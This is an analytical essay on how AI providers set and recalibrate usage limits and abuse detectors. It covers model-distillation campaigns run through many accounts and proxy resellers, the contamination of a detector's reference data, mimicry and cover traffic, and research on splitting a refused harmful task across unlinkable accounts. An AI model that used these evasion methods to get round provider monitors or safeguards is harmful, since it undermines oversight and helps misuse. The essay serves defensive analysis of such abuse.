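Suppose a provider had set a limit of 25 minutes per turn in September, expecting it to stop 0.1% of turns. If the share of turns longer than *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, the share that the same limit stops in January is

0.1% × (45/25)ᵃ

This is 0.18% if *a* is 1 and 0.32% if *a* is 2. Both values are assumptions, because Anthropic's article doesn't give the shape of the tail.

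Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code use at companies in spring 2026, gives a rough idea of the index. The 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentile lengths were 8, 27 and 94 minutes, which imply an *a* of about 1.3 between the first two and 1.8 between the last two. These lengths aren't comparable with Anthropic's because they include time when the agent was idle. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for another process to finish. Still, an index in this range suggests that the limit would stop between 0.2% and 0.3% of turns.

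If *a* is 1.5, the share is 0.24%. A developer who makes 1,000 turns a month would hit the limit 2.4 times a month on average, up from once.

Even if a monitor wrongly flags the same share of turns, growth in the number of users can give its reviewers more innocent cases to read. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If each person took as many turns as before, that growth would give reviewers more than five times as many innocent cases.

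In later data, Claude Code's 99.9th percentile does not appear to have kept rising at the autumn's pace. At that pace, it would have passed three hours by September 2026. In the *SWE-chat* logs, which cover January to September, it fluctuated and was 55 minutes for the whole period. The developers in those logs may be keener than most, so the 55 minutes doesn't show that the percentile rose after January. A provider that had raised its limit by extrapolating the autumn trend would probably have set it far too high.

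### Why ordinary use changes

Request length has changed even more than turn length. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025. Programming drove most of the increase. Coding requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly constant in length after spring 2025, when the category data begin. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50%.

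An average can rise like this without anyone writing longer prompts. Suppose coding prompts average 20,000 tokens and all others 3,000, and coding grows from 2% to 16% of requests. Coding's share of prompt tokens then rises from 12% to 56%, close to what OpenRouter saw, and the average prompt grows from 3,340 tokens to 5,720. A length cap that stops 5% of coding prompts and no others would stop 0.8% of all requests, up from 0.1%. Each coding prompt is as likely to hit the cap as before, so a provider that looked at coding separately would see no drift.

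Agents have since changed the mix of usage further. According to *Agent Token Usage Reaches 5.2x of Humans, but Real Bills Are ~2x* (2026), agents and people used about equal numbers of tokens on OpenRouter in early February 2026. By August, agents' use had grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold, so agents accounted for about 84% of the total. Mboizi (2026) points out in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* that much of what agents use is cached input. A limit that counts only newly processed text is therefore less affected by this growth.

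New users can lower the upper tail of a usage distribution, which is one of Anthropic's explanations for the fall after mid-January. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found that a prompt from a novice at a task led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert.

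Recalculating a limit after an influx of beginners can therefore hurt experienced users. Suppose experienced users exceed 45 minutes in 0.1% of their turns and new users in 0.02%, and each group makes half of all turns. The pooled rate is 0.06%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the provider would lower the limit to about 32 minutes (with an *a* of 1.5). Experienced users would then exceed the limit in 0.17% of their turns without having changed their behavior.

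The evidence on new models is mixed. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across releases, which suggests that users gradually trusted the agent with more. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, describes the same chart as rebounding when Opus 4.6 came out. In Jellyfish Research's data, the figure for Opus 4.7 jumped above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. The first people to try a model may be unusually ambitious, so data from a launch month are a poor basis for a lasting limit.

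What people use a product for also changes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. A detector that compares the content of requests with last autumn's could flag this year's legitimate work as unusual, even if the volume of requests stayed the same.

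Usage probably changes with the seasons too, but there is little evidence for this. Anthropic hypothesizes that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays and returned in January to more narrowly defined tasks, but data from one winter can't separate a holiday effect from the arrival of new users. Data from a second winter would help only if the product and its users had stayed roughly the same.

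Finally, users adapt to limits, as one Claude Code subscriber did by scheduling heavy work just after each weekly reset. If a service stops turns at 25 minutes, careful users will split their work into 20-minute pieces. The log will then contain few turns above 20 minutes, and a provider that recalculates the limit from it will lower the limit to about 20. Users who want a margin will then aim for 15. Repeated updates can lower the limit this way but can't raise it, because the log never contains turns longer than the limit.

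OpenAI's own staff can use Codex and ChatGPT as much as they want. Between November 2025 and June 2026, their median monthly token output rose at least tenfold in every job function, according to Johnston and colleagues. These workers are far from typical, but their use shows that median use, and not only the heaviest use, can change quickly.

More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week, and one person's agents can together work for more than 24 hours in a day. A monitor can therefore no longer treat more than 24 hours of activity in a day as proof that several people share an account.

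### Recalibrating a limit

Recalibration starts with a rolling window: the provider keeps the most recent weeks of legitimate use and drops the oldest data as new data arrive. The window should cover whole weeks, so that weekends always have the same weight. (This "window" is a period of time, unlike the batches of requests that a detector judges.)

The next step is a test for change, which counts how many recent cases exceed the current limit. Let *n* be the number of turns in the latest week, *k* the number over the limit, and *α* the share that the provider meant to stop. Then

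*z* = (*k* − *nα*) / √(*nα*(1 − *α*))

The numerator is the number of turns above the expected count, and the denominator is the typical random variation in that count. A service with 5,000 turns a day has 35,000 a week. If *α* is 0.1%, 35 of those turns should exceed the limit, give or take about six. A count of 53 gives a *z* of 3, which would rarely happen by chance. A *z* below −3 would mean the limit has become too loose.

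This test measures the tail directly, but it needs a lot of data. If the tail grew as fast as Claude Code's did that autumn, the expected count would take about seven weeks to reach 53, and by then the limit would already be stopping 50% more turns than intended. A service with ten times the traffic would reach a *z* of 3 in under three weeks.

The formula also assumes that turns are independent. One developer with a slow test suite might account for ten of the 35, so it is safer to count how many different people exceeded the limit and compare that with earlier weeks. A provider can make a similar check for a content-based detector by comparing recent benign requests with older ones, using the same distance measure that the detector applies to attacks.

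If the test shows a change, the provider calculates a new limit from the window, leaving out the latest week. It then checks that the new limit would stop about 0.1% of turns in that week. The held-out sample has to be recent. Liu and colleagues held out a random fifth of their benign requests, which fairly measures false positives at one point in time but can't show whether use has changed since. With only 35 stopped turns expected in a week, the check can detect a large error in the limit but not a small one.

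A person should then review the change before it takes effect, because the test doesn't show why more people are exceeding the limit. Reviewers can check whether the additional long turns come from thousands of accounts or a dozen new ones, and whether a product launch explains them. They can also run the proposed limit in shadow mode and count how many accounts already banned for abuse would have stayed under it.

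Whoever sets a limit should also ask whether it should follow usage at all. A cap meant to keep answers reliable, like Bing's limit on chat length, shouldn't rise just because people chat for longer.

### How quickly to update

A longer window makes the limit steadier, because the window contains more extreme cases, but also more out of date. The table shows the errors from fluctuation and from age for the service with 5,000 turns a day, assuming that its tail grows at the rate Claude Code's did in autumn 2025 and that *a* is 1.5. The errors are relative to the intended rate, so an excess of 13% means that the limit stops 0.113% of turns instead of 0.1%.

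| Window | Turns above the 99.9th percentile | Excess from old data | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 35 | 3% | ±17% |
| 14 days | 70 | 6% | ±12% |
| 28 days | 140 | 13% | ±8% |
| 90 days | 450 | 49% | ±5% |

The best window here is between two and four weeks. A service with ten times the traffic would do better with a one-week window, since its random error would be only about 5%. If use stopped growing, the 90-day window would be best for both services.

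Frequent changes also have a drawback that the table doesn't show. Customers can plan around a fixed limit of 25 or 45 minutes, but not around one that changes every Monday. A provider can recalculate the limit weekly but change it only when the new value differs by, say, 20%. Customers don't plan around a secret alarm threshold, so the provider can update it more often. The main risk then is that abuse gets into the data.

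### Abuse in the reference data

Automatic updating treats recent traffic as benign unless something has flagged it. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. Their detector compares each batch of requests with a pool of benign ones. They put attack requests into the pool, recalculated the threshold, and tested the detector on new batches, in a single run over all fourteen pairings of attack and normal requests.

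| Attack requests in the reference pool | Benign batches flagged | Batches with 5% attack traffic flagged | Batches with 10% attack traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The detector still flagged every batch made up entirely of attack requests. But with 5% contamination, it flagged most of the innocent batches and almost none of those with 5% attack traffic.

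The reason is that the detector measures distance from the reference pool, whatever the pool contains. With a clean pool, its score is proportional to *ρ*², where *ρ* is the attack share of the batch. If attack requests also make up a share *c* of the pool, the pool itself moves toward the attack traffic, and the score is instead proportional to

(*ρ* − *c*)²

A clean batch is as far from a pool with 5% attack traffic as a batch with 5% attack traffic is from a clean pool. The detector flagged 62.7% of clean batches when the pool was contaminated and 59.7% of contaminated batches when the pool was clean. A batch with the same share of attack traffic as the pool has an expected distance of zero, so it looks normal. Contamination hardly changes the threshold, because the provider calculates it by comparing parts of the same pool with each other.

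Contamination of 1% may be more dangerous in practice, because it causes no extra false alarms, and a provider that checked only its false positive rate would not notice it. For a batch with 5% attack traffic, the gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, which reduces the signal by 36%, and detection falls by about half.

An automatic update can make this worse each time it runs. Suppose every batch contains 5% attack traffic, and each week the provider replaces a fifth of its pool with batches that the detector didn't flag. After one update, the pool is 1% attack requests, and the detector catches about 31% of the batches instead of 60%. After two updates, the pool is 1.8% attack requests, and the share keeps rising toward 5%. The detector also raises fewer alarms as this happens, which could easily look like an improvement.

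Contamination affects a simple cap differently. If 0.5% of the cases in a log are abusive and all of them are very large, a cap set from that log to stop 1% of legitimate cases will stop only about 0.5% of them. This benefits legitimate users, but with a tail like Chai's, the cap is nearly twice as high as it should be, so each abuser can use nearly twice as much.

Liu and colleagues recommend several protections but did not test them. One is a trusted seed, a set of requests from customers whose work the provider knows well. A seed that never changes automatically can expose contamination, because if an updated detector suddenly flags many of its requests, the update is probably at fault. But this check would miss mild contamination, and the seed goes out of date like any other baseline, so people have to renew it by hand.

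They also recommend controlled updates. A provider might, for example, hold new data back for 30 days and remove data from any accounts it bans in the meantime. The delay reduces accuracy somewhat. For the service in the earlier table, it would raise the false positive rate by about another 30% while the tail was growing. To check for lost sensitivity, the provider could also mix known attack requests into benign batches after each update and count how many the detector still catches.

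Their last suggestion is to use a robust estimate, one that a small amount of bad data can't move far. The detector currently averages a batch's distance from 20 reference samples. If it used the median distance instead, a few contaminated samples would have little effect. But this would work only if the abuse were confined to a few samples, and the detector draws each sample at random from the whole pool, which spreads the contamination evenly. The provider would have to build each sample from a separate group of accounts, so that a campaign run from a few accounts stayed in a few samples.

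## Abusers who keep their traffic within the normal range

Someone who behaves like an ordinary customer will stay under any limit based on ordinary use. An abuser who needs more than one customer's share can open more accounts and keep the traffic on each within the normal range. Whether this works depends on how well the service can link the accounts and how much the abuser gives up by looking ordinary.

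### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic described campaigns to copy Claude in which MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. All three companies are Chinese, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google and OpenAI also reported coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies that month.

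In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba. According to Uren, Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers reported 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total for five campaigns at almost 200 million.

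| | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot alone | over 3.4 million | "hundreds" | roughly 3,400 to 34,000 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | up to about 860 in a day |

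A cap on each account would have affected some of these campaigns much more than others. Suppose every account in the February report was active for 30 days, and the service allowed 50 messages a day, or 1,500 per account. The average account made 670 exchanges, so it would never have reached the cap. Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400, so Moonshot would have lost more than half of its data unless it opened more accounts. It would have needed about 2,300 accounts to collect the same amount, still far fewer than the other campaigns used.

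A lower cap would also have raised the number of accounts the other campaigns needed, but it would have restricted ordinary users too. To double the number of accounts needed for 16 million exchanges in 30 days, from 24,000 to 48,000, the service would have had to limit each account to about 11 messages a day, roughly a fifth of what the average user in Nixon and colleagues' API logs sent.

Anthropic found the campaigns through evidence that connected the accounts, such as the payment methods and synchronized traffic that DeepSeek's accounts shared. Request metadata also led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and in Moonshot's case it matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fit the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest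 customers also switch quickly to new models, so this is weak evidence unless other signs already connect the accounts.

Some of this evidence was available only because the operators were careless, and more careful operators would leave fewer traces. Moonshot was harder to identify as a single operation because it used several kinds of account and several routes to Claude. The published cases also include only the ones Anthropic noticed.

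Proxy networks make the problem harder. Linking all of the more than 20,000 accounts in the network that Anthropic described would have exposed a reseller, but the service would still have had to separate the campaign's requests from those of unrelated customers. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't achieve much, because the networks' operators replace them.

### The companies' replies

None of the three companies had publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 and of using the results to develop its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

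Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This argument is weaker than it sounds because some customers must have had access to Fable earlier. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would restore customers' access after the US government lifted export controls. Moonshot could also have added Claude's answers late in training, which takes much less time than training a model from scratch.

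Neither point shows that Moonshot copied Fable. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claim lacked evidence, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations baseless and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

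Some American companies also objected to the direction of US policy. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter on July 24, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized data collection. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless accused six Chinese companies, the three from February plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

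Outsiders can't check who was behind the traffic without the providers' logs. Who ran it matters a lot for sanctions but less for usage limits, since a provider has reason to stop thousands of coordinated fraudulent accounts whoever is behind them.

### Detectors constrain only what they measure

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. David Wagner and Paolo Soto wrote about "mimicry attacks" on systems that monitor a computer for break-ins, and Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee later studied how attackers evade detectors of unusual network traffic. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw on both in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, where they describe mimicry as exploiting the gap between the features a detector can observe and the behavior it is meant to protect.

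A message cap limits how much each account sends, but one person can use several accounts. A detector that compares the topics of requests doesn't limit what someone later does with the answers. Each additional behavior the service measures leaves abusers less room, but an abuser who matches ordinary customers on all of them will get through, however accurate the measurements are.

Some abusers don't need to imitate ordinary users, because ordinary users make the requests. Uren describes a gray market of "transfer stations", proxies that sell Chinese customers access to American models. Some also sell logs of their customers' requests and the models' answers to companies that use them for distillation. The proxies' customers include students, professors, developers and hobbyists who ask questions for their own reasons. A content detector would not flag their requests, because the copying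 begins only after the answers have left the service.

### What imitation costs the abuser

Abusers who have to imitate ordinary use may gain less from their abuse. Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack that copied a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. When choosing requests, one version of the attack penalized those that would raise the detector's score, and the other favored those close to benign traffic.

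| Attack | Windows caught, 5% attack traffic | Windows caught, 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Penalty for raising the score | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Requests close to benign traffic | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

Guessing would get about half of the reviews right. The original copy was about 26 percentage points better than that and the disguised copies only about 17, so the attackers lost roughly a third of what they had gained by copying. In return, detection fell by at most 14 points, and only when attack requests made up 5% of the traffic.

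Staying within the normal range could hinder abusers much more or much less in other settings. This result comes from one task with one small model, and Liu and colleagues point out that a stronger attacker could choose from a larger pool of requests. The effect also depends on how much the abuser's needs differ from ordinary use. An attacker who needs odd sentences to explore a classifier loses a lot by avoiding them. Millions of developers ask Claude coding questions, so a company that wants its answers to such questions gives up little by staying within the normal range.

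Cover traffic, the innocent requests an abuser sends to hide the copying, also costs money. To keep copying requests to 5% of an account's traffic, an abuser has to send 19 innocent requests for each one. Sixteen million copying requests would then require 320 million requests in total. A proxy network removes most of this expense, because its other customers supply the innocent requests and pay for them.

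### A limit on what any defense can do

Copying a model takes so many requests that the abuser needs either very busy accounts or a great many accounts. Other kinds of abuse take only a few requests. Someone might split a task that a model would refuse into several harmless-looking requests, send each from a different account and put the answers together elsewhere. Sun and colleagues asked how well any service could stop this if it couldn't tell that the accounts belonged to one person.

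They gave an imaginary defender every advantage except that one. It can see all past requests, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. But some ordinary users want the same answers for innocent purposes, and nothing the service can see distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that the defender can achieve is

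max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

For a single harmful task, *D* is the number of innocent requests for the piece that the fewest innocent users ask for. *B* is the average number of innocent lookalike requests that the defender blocks during the attack.

Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces, and over the same period innocent users make 40 requests for the first, 25 for the second and 60 for the third. Blocking the second piece affects the fewest innocent requests, so *D* is 25. The attacker's request brings the total for that piece to 26, and all 26 look alike. If the defender blocks one at random, there is a 1/26 chance of stopping the attack and a 25/26 chance of blocking an innocent user. However many requests the defender blocks, each innocent request blocked lowers the attack's chance of success by 1/25 on average.

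If the defender blocks five innocent requests on average, the attacker therefore still has an 80% chance of success. To guarantee stopping the attack, the defender has to block all 25, which is a fifth of the 125 innocent lookalikes. If the defender is allowed to block only 1% of the 125, *B* is 1.25 and the attacker succeeds at least 95% of the time. A better language model wouldn't change this result, because the imaginary defender already understands every request perfectly.

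When there are several harmful tasks, *D* is the sum of the smallest number for each, and the formula gives the success rate for the task on which the attacker does best. The researchers' data contained 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent lookalikes, with a *D* of 1,998. A 1% budget allows about 114 blocks, so the attacker would succeed at least 94% of the time on some task. The defender could instead stop a quarter of the tasks, choosing those that require the fewest blocks, by denying 2.23% of the lookalikes. Stopping all 91 would mean denying 17.54%.

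### Recognizable customers and repeated attempts

The defender does much better if innocent requests come from accounts it recognizes. If the same established accounts regularly ask for a piece and the attacker asks from a new account, the defender can allow the established accounts and block the new one. In Sun and colleagues' data, this reduced attack success to zero while denying only about 0.8% of innocent lookalikes, compared with 17.54% when every innocent request also came from a new account.

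Retries greatly reduce this advantage. Even with familiar accounts and a budget of 1%, the lowest possible attack success rate is 37% if everyone may try each piece twice, and 92% if they may try 16 times. The defender has to block the attacker every time, and innocent newcomers who retry also use up the budget.

Retrying also gives the attacker information. In simulations, a program that adapted using only whether each request was allowed or blocked reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never adapted. The service doesn't get similar feedback, because it doesn't find out whether the person it blocked was an attacker.

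### Ten policies tested

Sun and colleagues then tested ten actual policies, one of which was to have no defense at all. The harmful tasks were synthetic cyberattack programs, run only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Each required two to six pieces. A policy could block at most 1% of innocent lookalikes and 0.5% of ordinary requests unrelated to any of the tasks. None of the ten stopped the attacks within those caps, even when the attacker had only one attempt at each piece. These are some of the results:

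| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Innocent lookalikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each request with a running summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Group similar requests and have a model judge suspicious groups | 100% | 0% |
| Match requests to known pieces and keep a record | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Keep an exact record of pieces across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Keep an exact record for each linked group of accounts | 100% | 0% |

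The last two rows show the dilemma most clearly. Both assume the service can tell exactly what each request provides, which no real service can. Pooling everyone's requests stops every attack, but the service then treats innocent strangers as accomplices. Keeping the records separate blocks nobody, including the attacker, because the attacker's new accounts never look connected.

The second policy is adapted from a system by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues that caught 81% to 87% of attacks in its original tests. A harder set of innocent requests probably explains part of the difference in results. But four of the policies relied on a language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request, and the innocent lookalikes all began with the same block of text, so the model seldom reached the request itself. The results for those four policies are therefore weak evidence of how well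 language models could tell attacks from innocent requests, but the mathematical limit doesn't depend on them.

In a test meant to show that a defense could succeed, one of the ten policies stopped every attack within the caps when the attacker had a single attempt, but 98.9% of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had two attempts at each piece. Defense was also easier when few innocent users wanted the same pieces, since there were fewer people to block by mistake.

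### How far the limit applies

The formula assumes that the service can't tell innocent requests for a piece from abusive ones, even from account history and timing, and that the attacker has no other way to get the pieces. It also assumes each request counts toward only one harmful task. If several tasks need the same piece, one block can disrupt all of them, so the defender does better. Nobody knows how closely real traffic fits these assumptions, because the researchers constructed the lookalikes and public logs don't show who combines answers outside the service.

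A provider could also set the cap higher than 1%. If innocent lookalikes make up one in 1,000 of a service's requests, blocking 17.54% of them denies fewer than one in 5,000 requests overall. A provider might reasonably accept that if the task could kill people. The denials would fall almost entirely on people in a few occupations, such as security engineers, but some of them could prove what they do through a program like OpenAI's Trusted Access.

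### Better linkage

The limit disappears if the service can tell which accounts belong to the same person, so one remedy is to collect more of the payment, network and timing evidence that exposed the copying campaigns. The benefit depends on the kind of abuse. If the service links and bans half of the accounts in a copying campaign, the campaign loses about half of its data. But if a harmful task is split across four accounts, the monitor may have to see all four together. If the service has an 80% chance of linking each of the other three accounts to the first, it links all four only about half of the time (0.8³).

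Linking more accounts to each other requires a provider to keep more records about everyone, including the great majority who have one account and don't abuse it. It can also lead the provider to restrict innocent people, since family members may share a payment card and hundreds of strangers may share a network address. A provider can reduce both problems by deleting the data after a few weeks and by requiring two independent links between accounts before it restricts anyone, though this would make slow or careful abusers harder to catch.

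Linkage can also help customers, as the result about familiar accounts shows. A provider that gives established customers more freedom can be stricter with new accounts without interrupting most of its users. Honest newcomers then face more interruptions, and abusers have a reason to buy or steal old accounts.

### A cost for new accounts

If an account costs *a* dollars to set up and makes *n* exchanges before the service bans it, each exchange costs the abuser at least *a*/*n*. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, that is about 3 cents per exchange if the service bans the account after 670 exchanges, and 30 cents if it does so after 67. A price on new accounts is therefore more effective when the service detects abuse faster.

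Limits based on ordinary use work best against abuse that needs high volume. At $20 each, 24,000 accounts cost $480,000, but splitting a task into four pieces across four accounts costs $80. Even 16 attempts at all four pieces, with a new account for each piece every time, would cost $1,280.

A simple fee would cost honest customers more in total than abusers. At $5 per account, a 24,000-account campaign would pay $120,000 and a million new customers would pay $5 million. A refundable deposit is fairer, because honest customers would get it back after a few months and banned abusers would lose it. It would still shut out people who can't spare the money or don't have a bank card.

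Uren reports that resellers now offer Claude to Chinese customers for as much as 70% to 90% below the official prices. They do this partly by collecting free sign-up credits in bulk and dividing one subscription among several users, and some cheat customers by substituting a weaker model. Smaller free credits would hurt resellers, but would also give students and small developers less to experiment with. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off when it strengthened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

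### Identity checks

A provider can ask each new customer for an identity document or a live face scan. According to Uren, gray-market intermediaries respond by producing fake documents, and if those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. Identity checks therefore don't reliably keep abusers out, but they raise the price of an account. Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, but an abuser who needs only four may still be able to afford them.

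The checks exclude people without suitable documents, and the provider has to protect the records it collects. The service may also later ban someone who sold their identity to an agent. Privacy-preserving credentials could avoid some of these problems. In one possible design, a trusted organization would confirm that a customer is a real person with no other account, without revealing who the customer is. Sun and colleagues mention such credentials as a possible defense but did not test them. The credentials wouldn't stop a recruited person from handing over a genuine one.

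None of these measures had closed the market by October 2026. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. The export controls that the US government lifted in June probably would have stopped copying, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models.

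### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also leave a suspected account open but make the responses it collects less useful. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillation requests. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the companies may soon notice the changes.

Like silently switching models, this is risky for wrongly flagged customers, who may rely on a worse answer without knowing it. A safer version would withhold only what is most useful for training, such as detailed reasoning, and leave the answer unchanged.

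### Sharing signs of abuse between companies

A campaign that spreads its requests over several providers looks smaller to each of them. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies they accuse also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The provider that blocked them sees only that the traffic has stopped, but if providers compared times, they might notice a similar stream starting elsewhere minutes later.

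Companies already share some information. Anthropic used observations from other companies to confirm some of its February attributions, and said it was passing technical indicators to AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company also shared intelligence from later cases where appropriate. Alibaba's campaign still grew to a record size that summer, but it might have grown larger without the sharing, so its size alone can't show whether sharing works.

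Sharing can also spread one company's mistakes. If a provider shared a list of 20,000 suspicious payment cards and 5% were wrong, 1,000 innocent people could lose access to every participating service, perhaps without learning which company had listed them. The companies could reduce this harm by treating a shared entry only as a reason to check their own evidence, giving each entry an expiry date, and telling each other when an appeal succeeds. They could also exchange scrambled versions of card numbers and addresses, which would let them find matches without sending each other readable lists of customers.
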